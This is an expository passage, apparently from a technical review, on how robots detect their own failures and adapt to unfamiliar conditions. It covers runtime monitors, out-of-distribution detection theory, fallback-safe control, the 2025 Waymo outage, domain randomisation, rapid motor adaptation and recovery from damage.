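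When failures are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a robot fails in 1% of its jobs, and its monitor catches 80% of failures but also raises an alarm in 5% of successful jobs. In 1,000 jobs it raises 8 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so only 14% of alarms are real. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the robot does after an alarm. If each stop takes one minute, a broken glass takes half an hour to clean up, and stopping prevents the breakage, then stopping saves time on average whenever the chance of breakage exceeds 1 in 30. *RESCUE* (2026) argues for judging monitors together with the interventions they trigger, rather than by prediction quality alone.

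### Unfamiliar inputs and actual failures

A robot can succeed in an unfamiliar situation, just as a delivery drone can ignore a strange bird in the distance. Agia and colleagues measured this effect in a simulation where two mobile robots had to close a box together. Their policy succeeded 91% of the time with familiar boxes and 41% of the time with boxes of new sizes and proportions. The table shows the results for several monitors, in percent. Each monitor's threshold was set using 50 runs with familiar boxes.

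| Monitor | Familiar boxes: failures caught | Familiar boxes: successes left alone | New boxes: failures caught | New boxes: successes left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in the policy's own features | 25 | 98 | 100 | 0 |
| Distance in the features of CLIP, a pretrained image model | 100 | 95 | 100 | 0 |
| Spread of the planned actions | 33 | 94 | 28 | 100 |
| Inconsistency between plans | 100 | 94 | 99 | 93 |
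| Vision-language model watching a video | 100 | 89 | 69 | 95 |
| Sentinel (inconsistency plus video) | 100 | 86 | 100 | 90 |

With new boxes, the distance scores flagged every run, including the successful ones, so they caught every failure. They correctly detected that the boxes were unfamiliar, but this did not show which runs would fail. The spread of the planned actions, which imitation learning matches to the variety in the demonstrations, missed about seven in ten of these failures.

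Distance scores cannot detect the reverse error, a failure in a situation that looks familiar. For example, a full jug can look exactly like an empty one. The inconsistency score can also miss these failures, because a robot can confidently put a plate in the wrong place without changing its plan. When Agia and colleagues introduced changes that mostly led to confident failures, the inconsistency score caught 44% of the failures.

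Sentinel therefore adds a vision-language model, which receives the task description and the video so far and judges whether the robot is making progress. Together the two parts caught 93%, but false alarms rose by 7 percentage points. When given only one image instead of the video, the same model flagged every run. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is fast enough for a robot that has stalled but too slow for one about to hit something.

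On a real robot that had to push a chair into place, Sentinel detected all 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successful runs. With only 10 failures tested, its true miss rate could still be as high as about one in four (the exact 95% upper bound).

### From single tasks to general-purpose robots

Robots fail in too many ways to list, so Xu and colleagues tested whether a monitor can detect failures without being trained on any. Their system, FAIL-Detect, combines a score learned from successful demonstrations with a threshold that varies over time. In simulation, robots put a nut on a peg, moved a drinks can, hung up a tool and passed a hammer from one arm to another. In the shifted version, the camera jumped up by 10 cm partway through. A real two-armed Franka robot folded a red towel and cleaned up a spill. In the shifted versions of these tasks, the towel to be folded was crumpled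 and had an unfamiliar spatula beside it, and the cleaning towel was green, while the training data had only white and grey ones.

The researchers report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged as failures. Random guessing would get 50%. FAIL-Detect averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Those averages use the best of several scores in each case, so an engineer who had to choose one score beforehand would do somewhat worse. The researchers' own score, logpZO, was the most consistent.

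Thresholds set in familiar conditions still worked when the camera was moved but did badly on the real robot. When the towel was crumpled or green, several scores flagged most runs, including successful ones. Successful runs with these towels were often slow or jerky, and Xu and colleagues suggest that some should perhaps count as failures. Thresholds set from successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but collecting those runs requires letting the robot work there first. The learned scores also sometimes relied on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, and made little use of the camera images.

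Nearly every job may be unfamiliar to a VLA in some way, so a monitor that treats novelty as failure would be useless. *SAFE* (2025) instead trains a small network on the VLA's internal features, using both successful and failed runs from several tasks. The idea is that these features look similar whenever the VLA is failing, whatever the task. In one analysis, the features moved into a shared "failure zone" after a robot dropped a pot it had been handling normally.

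The tests covered OpenVLA, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_0$-FAST, a faster-training variant of $\pi_0$, and held some tasks back from the monitor's training. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random failed run gets a higher score than a random successful one; chance is 50%. In simulation, SAFE averaged 81.4% on tasks it had trained on and 78.0% on new ones. The Mahalanobis distance did almost as well on the training tasks, at 80.3%, but fell to 67.5% on the new ones. The probabilities that the VLAs assigned to their own actions predicted failure poorly, averaging between 48% and 62%.

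On new tasks with $\pi_0$-FAST, a distance score and an inconsistency score both beat SAFE by four to five points. SAFE's main practical advantage is speed. It adds less than a millisecond to each step, while drawing ten action plans makes $\pi_0$-FAST more than twice as slow. In tests on a real Franka arm, with 30 successes and 30 failures collected for each of 13 tasks, one version of SAFE again ranked first on tasks held back from its training.

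Monitors developed in 2026 try to remove some of these limits:

- *VLA-FAIL* (2026) needs no failed runs. It combines a Mahalanobis distance with a consistency check on plans that the robot has already made, so it doesn't have to draw extra ones.
- *VLA-Scope* (2026) estimates from the first image and the instruction what kind of shift the robot faces, and uses the answer when it predicts failure.
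- *ReAP* (2026) predicts the consequences of a planned action and estimates the risk before the robot carries it out.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (November 2026) reports the most informative result for unfamiliar conditions. Its monitor, VLA-TuG, has stated limits on both false alarms and missed failures. On tasks outside its training data, those limits still held in up to 86% of runs, while the limits of other monitors held in at most 21%. Such guarantees can therefore lapse easily when conditions change, and even 86% is a best case. VLA-TuG also learned from the part of each run before the failure, which raised early detection by up to 30% over the strongest learned alternative at the same false-alarm rate. It also predicts the type of failure, which could help a robot decide, for example, whether to grip an object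 again or put it down.

### When detection cannot be learned

Better scores cannot remove every limit, because a detector that learns only from familiar data lacks information about what it has to detect. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), made this precise. Let $\alpha$ be the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector meets in use. Let $R^{\text{in}}$ be its error rate on familiar inputs and $R^{\text{out}}$ its error rate on unfamiliar ones. Its overall error rate is

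$$R^{\alpha} = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}} + \alpha\,R^{\text{out}}.$$

Detection counts as learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar data, can get as close as we like to the lowest error rate that any available detector could reach. The algorithm must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

When familiar and unfamiliar situations can look the same, a robot cannot learn from familiar examples alone which detector makes the fewest errors. Suppose the kitchen robot has only ever lifted empty jugs that all look the same, and a proportion $\alpha$ of the jugs it will now meet are unfamiliar. Half of the unfamiliar jugs are full but look identical to the empty ones, and the other half have a different shape. The detector should flag the different shape. If it also flags the usual look, it is wrong about every empty jug and its error rate is $1-\alpha$.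 If it doesn't, it misses the full jugs and its error rate is $\alpha/2$. Flagging the usual look is better when $\alpha$ exceeds two thirds, but the robot cannot estimate $\alpha$ from training data that contain only empty jugs, however many there are.

Fang and colleagues proved that if the familiar and unfamiliar data can be anything, detection is not learnable for any set of detectors that offers a real choice. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends this work with a similar result for the area under the ROC curve, so switching to a measure that needs no threshold does not avoid the problem.

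Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that detection can remain unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap and the detector is unrestricted. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and an input in one of these gaps may be unfamiliar or may be a familiar one that has not come up yet. The examples are consistent with either possibility.

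Extra assumptions make detection possible again. One is a minimum distance $\tau$ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The detector can accept everything within $\tau$ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly flags fewer familiar ones as the examples accumulate. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, we can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Garov and Chaudhuri showed that detection is also possible if there are limits on how abruptly the density of the data can change and the familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. Fang and colleagues proved that a detector can be learned when the number of possible inputs is finite, the familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, and the set of detectors to choose from is rich enough.

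These conditions are plausible for images that differ clearly in content and style, as many benchmark images do. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest this may partly explain why detectors do better in practice than the pessimistic theorems imply. The conditions are much less plausible for the jugs, but whether there is a gap depends on the sensors. Full and empty jugs overlap completely in camera images but lie far apart on a force sensor in the wrist, so adding that sensor can let the robot distinguish them when a better algorithm could not.

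The theorems concern familiarity, so they do not apply directly to a monitor such as SAFE, which predicts failure and learns from failed runs as well as successful ones. Such a monitor still has no examples of failures that nobody has recorded.

### Keeping a safe option open

The simplest fallback after an alarm is to stop. That works for a robot standing at a table, but a robot that stops while pouring will spill liquid on the counter, and a drone cannot stop in the air for long. The robot therefore has to take its fallback into account before the alarm. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) builds this into model predictive control (MPC), in which the controller plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first and then plans again.

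They start by defining where the robot can be safe without the learned vision system. A recovery set $X_R$ is a set of safe states that the robot can stay in using only its trusted sensors. With $f$ for the dynamics, $g(x)$ for the reading of the trusted sensors, $\pi_R$ for a simple recovery policy and $w$ for disturbances within a known range $W$,

$$f\big(x, \pi_R(g(x)), w\big) \in X_R \quad \text{for all } x \in X_R \text{ and } w \in W.$$

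For a drone, the recovery set might contain all states in which it sits in an empty field with its motors off. It doesn't need to see obstacles to stay safe there. Spacecraft do something similar in safe mode, shutting down nonessential systems and waiting for instructions.

At every step, the controller makes two plans. The normal plan uses the vision system to carry out the task. The backup plan uses only the trusted sensors and must reach the recovery set within a fixed number of steps. The controller changes the normal plan as little as possible, but it never takes an action that would leave it without a backup plan. The drone may therefore take a slightly longer route to stay within reach of a field.

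The speed of the monitor matters here too. Suppose the kitchen robot has half a metre of clear floor ahead and can brake at 1 m/s². If the monitor takes $d$ seconds to raise an alarm, the robot's speed $v$ has to satisfy

$$vd + \frac{v^2}{2} \le 0.5.$$

The robot can move at 0.96 m/s with a delay of 0.04 seconds, but has to slow to 0.31 m/s with a delay of 1.45 seconds, the time Sentinel took to compute its score in Xu and colleagues' test.

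Engineers also have to decide how large an error in the vision system counts as a fault. A higher threshold triggers the fallback less often, but it makes the robot more cautious all the time because the normal plan has to allow for larger errors.

The main test used a simulated aircraft taxiing down a runway with a vision system trained on clear mornings. In one demonstration without the fallback, rain began after 20 seconds, the position estimates immediately went wrong, and the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs. With the fallback, the researchers could certify the system as safe in such conditions with a low rate of false alarms, using far fewer examples than it took to train the vision system.

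Unlike Sentinel, this method offers a guarantee about safety in the shifted conditions, but it requires examples from those conditions. It therefore suits shifts that engineers can foresee, such as taking an aircraft trained on American runways to Europe for a few trial runs. The guarantee also assumes that the trusted sensors stay accurate and that disturbances stay within the known range. If a new situation breaks either assumption, the backup plan can fail too.

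### Asking a language model or a person

Many alarms are triggered by things that do not matter. A plate with a cartoon on it may be further from the training data than a child's hand at the edge of the table, but only the hand is a reason for the robot to stop. Distance scores do not include the general knowledge needed to tell the two apart, but language models have it.

A large model may answer too late, so *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) combines two stages. A fast detector uses embeddings, a language model's numerical summaries of its input, to check whether the current scene resembles familiar ones. A slower language model runs only when the scene is unfamiliar, to assess whether the anomaly matters and what to do.

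The robot has to stay safe while it waits for the model's answer. At half a metre per second, it would travel 7 metres in the 14 seconds that GPT-4o took to respond in Agia and colleagues' tests. Until the answer arrives, the controller has to make sure the robot can still carry out any response the model might choose, for example by slowing down so that it can still stop or go round an obstacle. The answer can also be wrong. GPT-4o missed 31% of failures in the test with new boxes. Today's models are much more capable, but calibrating them for an event that nobody foresaw is as hard as it is for any other monitor.

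Sometimes a robot can interpret the scene but can't tell what people want. If told to "put the glass away", it might choose the cupboard or the dishwasher. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method that uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask for help. According to Xu and colleagues, KnowNo builds a set of plausible actions from a language model's suggestions and requests human help when the set is ambiguous.

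Engineers set the threshold much as before. Suppose they collect 99 instructions for which they know the right action, and for each one they subtract the probability that the language model gave the right action from one. If the 95th smallest result is 0.8, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.2. For the glass, the model might give 0.55 to the dishwasher, 0.35 to the cupboard and 0.10 to the bin. Two actions remain, so the robot asks. If the dishwasher had 0.9, only that action would remain and the robot would go ahead.

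For instructions like those in the calibration set, the remaining actions include the right one at least 95% of the time. Sentinel's threshold gives no such guarantee about including the right answer, but this guarantee also holds only in familiar conditions. For a new kind of request, the language model may never have suggested the right action.

### When every robot asks at once

A robot that asks a person for help also needs somebody to be free to answer. An outage that cut power to up to 130,000 customers in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 tested this for Waymo's driverless taxis. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

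According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation that this is the safest choice. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused its service in the area, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

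Waymo's account gives no figures for the requests or the waiting times, but invented numbers can show how quickly such a backlog can grow. If each of 1,000 cars asks for help once every ten hours, 100 requests arrive an hour. Five people who need a minute for each request can answer 300 an hour, so they are idle most of the time. If a power cut makes every car ask once within an hour, 700 of the 1,000 requests are still waiting at the end of that hour. The last car in the queue then has to wait more than two hours.

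A dark traffic light was therefore a familiar situation for each car, but the outage broke the assumption that requests for help from across the fleet would come at different times. Testing one car at a time would not have revealed this problem, however many dark signals the tests included. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

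The fallback also became less safe as more cars used it. One car waiting in the street with its hazard lights on is mostly a nuisance, but many can block a junction that emergency vehicles need. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the stalled taxis were blocking one another. Clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

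Waymo responded by revising its emergency procedures and giving its cars information about regional outages, so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This information should reduce the number of requests for help in the next power cut. It would not help if a different event, such as a flood or a mobile network failure, caused the whole fleet to send requests at once. To handle that, a fleet needs either many more people on call than on a normal day or a safe place to wait that each car can reach without help.

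## Simulated variation and fast adaptation of movement

A driverless taxi can stop and wait for help, but a walking robot that steps on ice has a fraction of a second before it falls, which is too little time for anyone to help. Stopping mid-stride may also cause the fall. Engineers therefore train legged robots in simulation on many surfaces, with many loads and faults, so that the control policy learns to adjust while the robot walks.

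### The gap between simulation and reality

Robots can train in simulation quickly and without being damaged. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated four-legged robot for 1.2 billion control steps in about a day, on a desktop computer with one graphics processor. A real robot running at 100 control steps per second would need 139 days of non-stop walking to get the same practice, and it would fall often.

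A policy that walks well in simulation may fall over on a real floor because of a dynamics shift. According to Kumar and colleagues, this shift occurs because the real robot differs from its model, real ground varies more than simulated ground, and simulators are poor at calculating contact forces and the behaviour of soft surfaces.

One remedy is to make the simulator more accurate, for example by recording how the real motors respond and fitting a model to the recordings. Engineers have to repeat the measurements for every new robot, and even with a perfect model of the robot, they wouldn't know what ground it will walk on.

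### Domain randomisation

The alternative is to train the policy in many different simulations and hope that reality resembles one of them. In domain randomisation, the software draws the simulator's settings at random from ranges that engineers choose. Kumar and colleagues varied friction between 0.05 and 4.5, the load on the robot's back between 0 and 6 kg, and its motor strength by 10% either way. For a policy that uses cameras, engineers also vary colours, textures and lighting.

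Researchers can also vary delays in simulation. Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs*, controlled their robots over WiFi, which sometimes lags, so at each step their simulated robot carried out either the newest command or the previous one, with equal probability.

Let $c$ stand for one complete set of simulator settings and $p(c)$ for the distribution that engineers draw it from. The policy's performance under those settings is its expected total reward,

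$$J(\pi, c) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Domain randomisation looks for the policy with the best average over all settings:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\big[J(\pi, c)\big].$$

This average excludes settings outside the chosen ranges, so optimizing it gives no reason to expect good performance there. Very wide ranges would include more settings, but they have a drawback when the policy cannot tell which settings it faces.

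Suppose a robot earns one point per metre walked and loses 10 points if it falls. It can walk at 1 m/s on a dry floor, but on a wet floor it falls at any speed above 0.3 m/s. One floor in ten is wet, and the robot walks for one second on each floor. If it has to use the same speed on all floors, the fast gait earns $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 10 = -0.1$ points on average and the slow gait earns 0.3. The best single policy therefore walks slowly even on dry floors. A robot that could tell wet floors from dry ones and adjust its speed would earn $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.93$ points on average.

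Kumar and colleagues saw such caution in their own simulations. A policy trained with plain domain randomisation succeeded in 62.4% of runs, while one given the true settings succeeded in 76.2% and walked further.

Randomisation is still widely used, now at a much larger scale. *Introducing Helix 02*, the robot maker Figure's account of its humanoid, describes a controller for balance and whole-body movement that was trained entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 randomised environments running in parallel.

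### Rapid motor adaptation

Rapid motor adaptation (RMA), a method from Kumar and colleagues, lets the robot move less cautiously by having it estimate the conditions it is in. Training has two phases, both in simulation.

In the first phase, the policy receives information that a real robot would not have. Seventeen numbers, $e_t$, describe the load and its position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction and the height of the ground. A small network $\mu$ compresses them into eight numbers, $z_t$, and the policy uses these together with the robot's current state $x_t$ and its last action:

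$$z_t = \mu(e_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(x_t, a_{t-1}, z_t).$$

Reinforcement learning trains $\mu$ and $\pi$ together, so $z_t$ comes to hold whatever is useful for choosing the next movement.

In the second phase, another network, the adaptation module $\phi$, learns to estimate $z_t$ from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second:

$$\hat z_t = \phi(x_{t-50:t-1},\, a_{t-50:t-1}).$$

This is possible because a joint never moves exactly as commanded, and the discrepancy depends on the conditions. For example, a leg may be slipping if it swings further than expected, or carrying a heavy load if it lags. The true $z_t$ is available in simulation, so the module can learn by reducing the squared error $\lVert \hat z_t - z_t \rVert^2$.

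As with DAgger, the training data have to include the robot's own mistakes. Kumar and colleagues therefore had the robot walk using the module's estimates, which were poor at first, and trained the module on the resulting states.

The two networks then run on the real robot without further training. The policy outputs an action 100 times a second and the module updates its estimate 10 times a second, rates that a cheap onboard computer can handle.

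The module doesn't have to identify the cause of a change. A heavier load and weaker motors may produce nearly the same movements and require nearly the same response, in which case confusing them makes no difference. HYDRA's repair in Angry Birds worked for the same reason. In simulation, RMA succeeded in 73.5% of runs, close to the 76.2% for the policy given the true settings. A version that estimated the physical settings themselves succeeded in 56.5%.

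In 2021, Kumar and colleagues tested RMA on the A1, a 12 kg four-legged robot, without camera input. It crossed sand, mud and tall grass without failing, walked down steps on a hiking trail in 70% of trials and crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90%. On the oil, part of the estimate $\hat z_t$ changed when the feet began to slip and stayed changed while the surface was slippery. The robot could carry up to 12 kg, twice the heaviest load in training. With the adaptation module switched off, it rarely fell under loads above 8 kg, but it did not move forward. Each indoor test had only five trials, so even a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

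### A cautious mode for unfamiliar conditions

The adaptation module gives an estimate for any recent history, including one unlike anything in its training. If the estimate is wrong, the policy may pick a gait that makes matters worse. *GRAM* (Queeney, Cai and colleagues, 2024; published in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters*, May 2026) adds a measure of how reliable the estimate is and a cautious way of walking for when the estimate is unreliable.

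To measure reliability, their module takes random numbers as an extra input. Training pushes it to give the same estimate whatever those numbers are, but this works only on histories like those in the training data. On unfamiliar histories the estimates tend to spread out. The robot computes eight of them at each step, with mean $\hat\mu$ and total variance $\hat\sigma^2$, and uses

$$\hat z_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,z_{\text{rob}} + \alpha_t\,\hat\mu, \qquad \alpha_t = e^{-\beta \max(\hat\sigma^2 - \delta,\; 0)}.$$

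Here $z_{\text{rob}}$ is a fixed vector of zeros that makes the robot walk cautiously. Queeney and colleagues set $\delta$ to the 90th percentile of the variance in familiar conditions. When the variance is below $\delta$, $\alpha_t = 1$ and the robot adapts fully. They set $\beta$ so that $\alpha_t$ drops to 0.01 at the 99th percentile. Halfway between those two variances, $\alpha_t$ is 0.1, so the robot already walks mostly in its cautious mode.

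The policy learns this mode by training with $z_{\text{rob}}$ as its input while a second network is trained to knock the robot over. This opponent pushes the robot's body 5% of the time and learns which direction does the most harm. By the end of training, its pushes change the robot's speed by up to 1 m/s.

GRAM builds a monitor and a fallback into one policy, and it blends in the fallback gradually instead of switching to it. This design seems to matter, because two separately trained policies with a threshold for switching between them did no better than adaptation alone in the most unfamiliar conditions.

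Queeney and colleagues trained every policy on flat, solid ground, with at most 3 kg of added weight. The moderate changes in their simulated tests were 6 kg of added weight, a 5° slope, 5 cm bumps and a frozen hip joint. The large ones were 9 kg, a 10° slope, 10 cm bumps and any one joint frozen. The table scores how well each policy followed a commanded speed in simulation, from 0 to 1. It also gives successes in the hardest tests on a real Go2, another four-legged robot.

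| Method | Familiar conditions | Moderate changes | Large changes | Hardest real tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 15 of 15 |
| Training against pushes only | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 12 of 15 |
| Adaptation only, as in RMA | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 2 of 15 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.43 | not tested |

In the real tests, the robot had to walk 6 metres with a 9 kg load, across a slippery whiteboard, or down a ramp onto foam. With the adaptation-only policy, it often fell just as the ground changed. With the policy trained only against pushes, it took a wide, cautious stance and sometimes got stuck. In four easier tests, including one with a frozen hip joint, the robot succeeded every time with all three methods, but it was fastest with GRAM, averaging 8.2 seconds against 8.7 and 9.4 with the others.

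GRAM's lead over adaptation alone is far too large to be due to chance. Its lead over training against pushes is less certain, because if the two were equally reliable, the other method would still have all three failures about 11% of the time. The adaptation-only result is also weak evidence of how well RMA can perform at its best, since Kumar and colleagues had trained their version on uneven ground.

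Widening the training range can make the cautious mode unnecessary. When Queeney and colleagues included loads of up to 9 kg in training, adaptation alone did best with a 9 kg load. The policy trained against pushes was too conservative. GRAM classified the load as familiar and performed about as well as adaptation alone. The cautious mode is therefore most useful for conditions that engineers did not think to simulate.

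### Recovery from damage

A broken leg changes the robot itself. Until the 2010s, the usual approach was to diagnose the fault with extra sensors and then follow a plan that engineers had written for it. This fails if the dinosis is wrong or nobody wrote a plan. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues had the robot search for a gait that still worked, without diagnosing the fault.

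Before their six-legged robot walked anywhere, the researchers used a simulation of the intact robot to build a map of about 13,000 gaits. The map sorted gaits by the share of time each leg spent on the ground and kept the fastest one found for each combination of these shares.

When the damaged robot slowed down, it tried a promising gait from the map and measured its speed. A statistical model then corrected the predicted speed of that gait and, to a lesser degree, of similar ones. If a gait that relies on the middle left leg fails because the leg is missing, the model also lowers its predictions for other gaits that rely on that leg, so the robot can rule out a whole family with one test. The search stopped when a gait reached 90% of the best speed still predicted for any gait on the map. For example, if the best predicted speed was 0.22 m/s, a gait measured at 0.20 m/s would end the search.

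Cully and colleagues tested a walking robot with one leg shortened, unpowered or missing, and with two legs missing. The damage slowed a standard hand-designed gait from 0.24 m/s to about 0.04 m/s. The search found gaits with median speeds of 0.17 to 0.24 m/s, typically after eight trials and 66 seconds.

*Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery*, by Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2016), extended the idea to robots that avoid obstacles and keep working on their task while they learn, without needing anyone to return them to the start after each trial.

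Newer policies can adapt within a few strides, without a separate search. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) trained one policy on about 100,000 randomly generated simulated robots with two or four legs, some of them on wheels. The policy gets no description of its body and has to infer it from its own movements. It can use up to about 18 seconds of history, compared with half a second for RMA. It adapts through in-context learning, without changing the network's parameters.

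Liu and colleagues tested the policy in simulation on ten commercial and research robots that were not in the training data. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal, it averaged 0.96 at first and 0.98 after five seconds of practice. Policies trained for each robot averaged 0.99. A policy that received a description of the body but had a short memory averaged 0.78.

They then changed real robots in ways that the training had not included:

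- With one knee locked, a four-legged robot tipped forwards, shifted its weight back and walked on three legs after two to three seconds.
- After the researchers cut off its lower legs, a robot stepped in place at first and then learned to swing its thighs widely. The paper gives the recovery time as 7 to 8 seconds in one place and as tens of seconds in another.
- On stilts, a robot took a few unsteady steps and then adjusted its timing.
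- Upright on two legs without ankle motors, a robot fell before it could adapt, but it kept the memory of the fall and walked on the third attempt.

*The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025), from Skild AI, where Liu and colleagues work, reports that a robot controlled by a policy trained for a single robot flipped over when its lower legs were gone. The demonstrations are impressive, but neither account gives the number of failed trials. Training also took 500 times as much computation as training a policy for one robot.

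Much of the 2026 research covers faults that engineers can specify in advance. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) worked with a 68 kg robot, which is too heavy to catch itself with quick steps as a small robot can. In training, one random joint lost three quarters of its power at a random moment. Whenever the robot still followed its commands well, they made the joint slightly weaker in the next run, until it had no power. The policy also learned to change the rhythm of the robot's steps.

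The robot had no sensor for faults, so the policy had to infer them from its recent movements. Two consecutive readings worked much better than one, and longer histories added little. In simulation, the robot climbed stairs and walked on 13° ramps with a dead joint. After losing a knee, the hardest kind of fault, it often switched to walking on three legs. On the real robot, Gravina and colleagues showed a recovery on flat ground but reported no success rate. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) covers faults as severe as the loss of both hind legs, after which the robot drags its body along.

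Yu and colleagues changed the hardware as well. They build robots from identical modules, each with two links, a motor, a battery and sensors, so the failure of one part cannot disable the whole machine. They trained a policy on one set of amputations, and it also kept the robot moving after amputations not included in its training. The robots walked outdoors on sand, mud and gravel, although they had been trained only on a simulated flat surface. In Northwestern University's *evolved robots are born to run and refuse to die* (2026), Sam Kriegman, who led the research, said that the robots could survive "being chopped in half". They cannot yet reattach a lost module by themselves.

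Other researchers use the same kind of training to make one policy work on different intact robots. *PolyMorph* (2026) controls real robots with different numbers of legs without retraining for each one. *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) does this for humanoids, but engineers still had to choose randomisation ranges for each robot.

### Why walking is ahead of handling objects

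Most of these results are about walking, probably because it is easier to simulate than handling objects. Liu and colleagues expect their approach to work for any skill that robots can practise on a huge scale in simulation. For walking, the simulator needs a body and some ground, and the reward for following the commanded speed without falling is nearly the same everywhere. A robot putting away the contents of one kitchen cupboard has to handle dozens of shapes and weights, and things that bend, spill or break. Much of that job involves contact and soft materials, which simulators get wrong.

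Walking also gives the robot frequent evidence at little risk. Each foot of Gravina and colleagues' robot lands 1.25 times a second at its default rhythm, and the robot can usually correct one bad step with the next. A robot arm, by contrast, finds out how heavy a jug is only by lifting it, and it may not get another try after a bad grip.

Robot arms can also adapt quickly to damage. Cully and colleagues tried 14 kinds of damage on an arm with eight joints, which had to drop a ball into a bin. The arm usually found a way to reach the bin in under 30 seconds and fewer than ten trials. The task required information about how the arm moved, but almost none about the ball. *OmniAct* (2026) reports that control can transfer to robots with unfamiliar bodies in manipulation tasks.

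When a robot both walks and uses an arm, the problems of the two tasks combine. *FT-WBC* (2026) points out that a legged robot leans its body to extend its arm's reach, and that the arm's weight shifts its balance. A dead motor in one leg can therefore put a shelf out of reach even if the robot can still walk.

RMA and GRAM also adjust only how a robot moves. A kitchen robot that slips on the wet floor can use its joint readings to correct its stride, but it can't use them to work out which cupboard the plates belong in.

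### Conditions the simulator cannot represent

A robot can handle some conditions that were missing from its simulator. Kumar and colleagues' robot crossed mud and foam, although its simulator had neither. A foot that sinks or sticks probably affects the joints much as some mixture of slope, load and friction would, and the robot's response to that mixture was good enough to get it across.

This stops working when the policy has learned no suitable response. Each value of $z$ selects one of the gaits learned in training, so a better estimate of $z$ cannot add a new one. Cully and colleagues' map has the same limit. They built it with an intact robot, and if the damage rules out every gait in the map, the search can only return the least bad of them.

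Adaptation can also worsen performance. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery*, a 2026 paper, weakened a simulated humanoid's leg motors and stiffened its joints by increasing amounts. Under some of the more severe faults, the policy that adapted did worse than the same policy left unchanged. GRAM's cautious mode is meant to prevent such harm, but Queeney and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on how well the opponent in training represents the worst cases. Pushes approximate the effects of a slippery floor reasonably well, but those of a jammed leg less well. With a random joint frozen and the other large changes, GRAM scored only 0.58 even in simulation.

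Finally, the robot has to stay upright long enough to gather evidence. RMA had no camera, so it could react to a drop only after a foot had gone over the edge. Kumar and colleagues report that sudden falls on stairs sometimes made it fail. LocoFormer's memory of earlier falls helps only if the robot can get up and try again, which is easy to arrange in a laboratory but not after a fall down a shaft.

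## Broad pretraining and work in unseen places

Simulators get contact and soft materials wrong, so engineers who want a robot to handle objects in unfamiliar homes rely mostly on real-world recordings. They train one large model on recordings of many tasks in many places, a step called pretraining, and then adapt it to a particular job. They hope that with enough varied data, most new situations will resemble something in the recordings.

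Nobody can record every kitchen, so broad pretraining also depends on the model recombining what it has learned. Suppose kitchens differ in only four ways (the lamp, the worktop, the cups and the cupboard handles), with 20 equally common versions of each. That makes $20^4 = 160{,}000$ possible kitchens but only 80 separate things to learn. After recordings from 100 random kitchens, a new kitchen has a less than 0.1% chance of exactly matching one of them, but only about a 2% chance of containing a lamp, worktop, cup or handle missing from the recordings. A policy that can deal with each of these separately is therefore ready for almost any of the 160,000 kitchens, unlike one that has learned a shortcut, such as recognising the task from the camera angle.

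Broad pretraining on web text has already worked for language models. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder argues that robot learning will follow the same path, with large-scale imitation followed by reinforcement learning in simulation. Vedder calls the web a "Novelty Pump" because almost every new page added something the models had not seen. Robots have no similar source of data, since hardly anybody records arm movements unless a robotics company pays for it.

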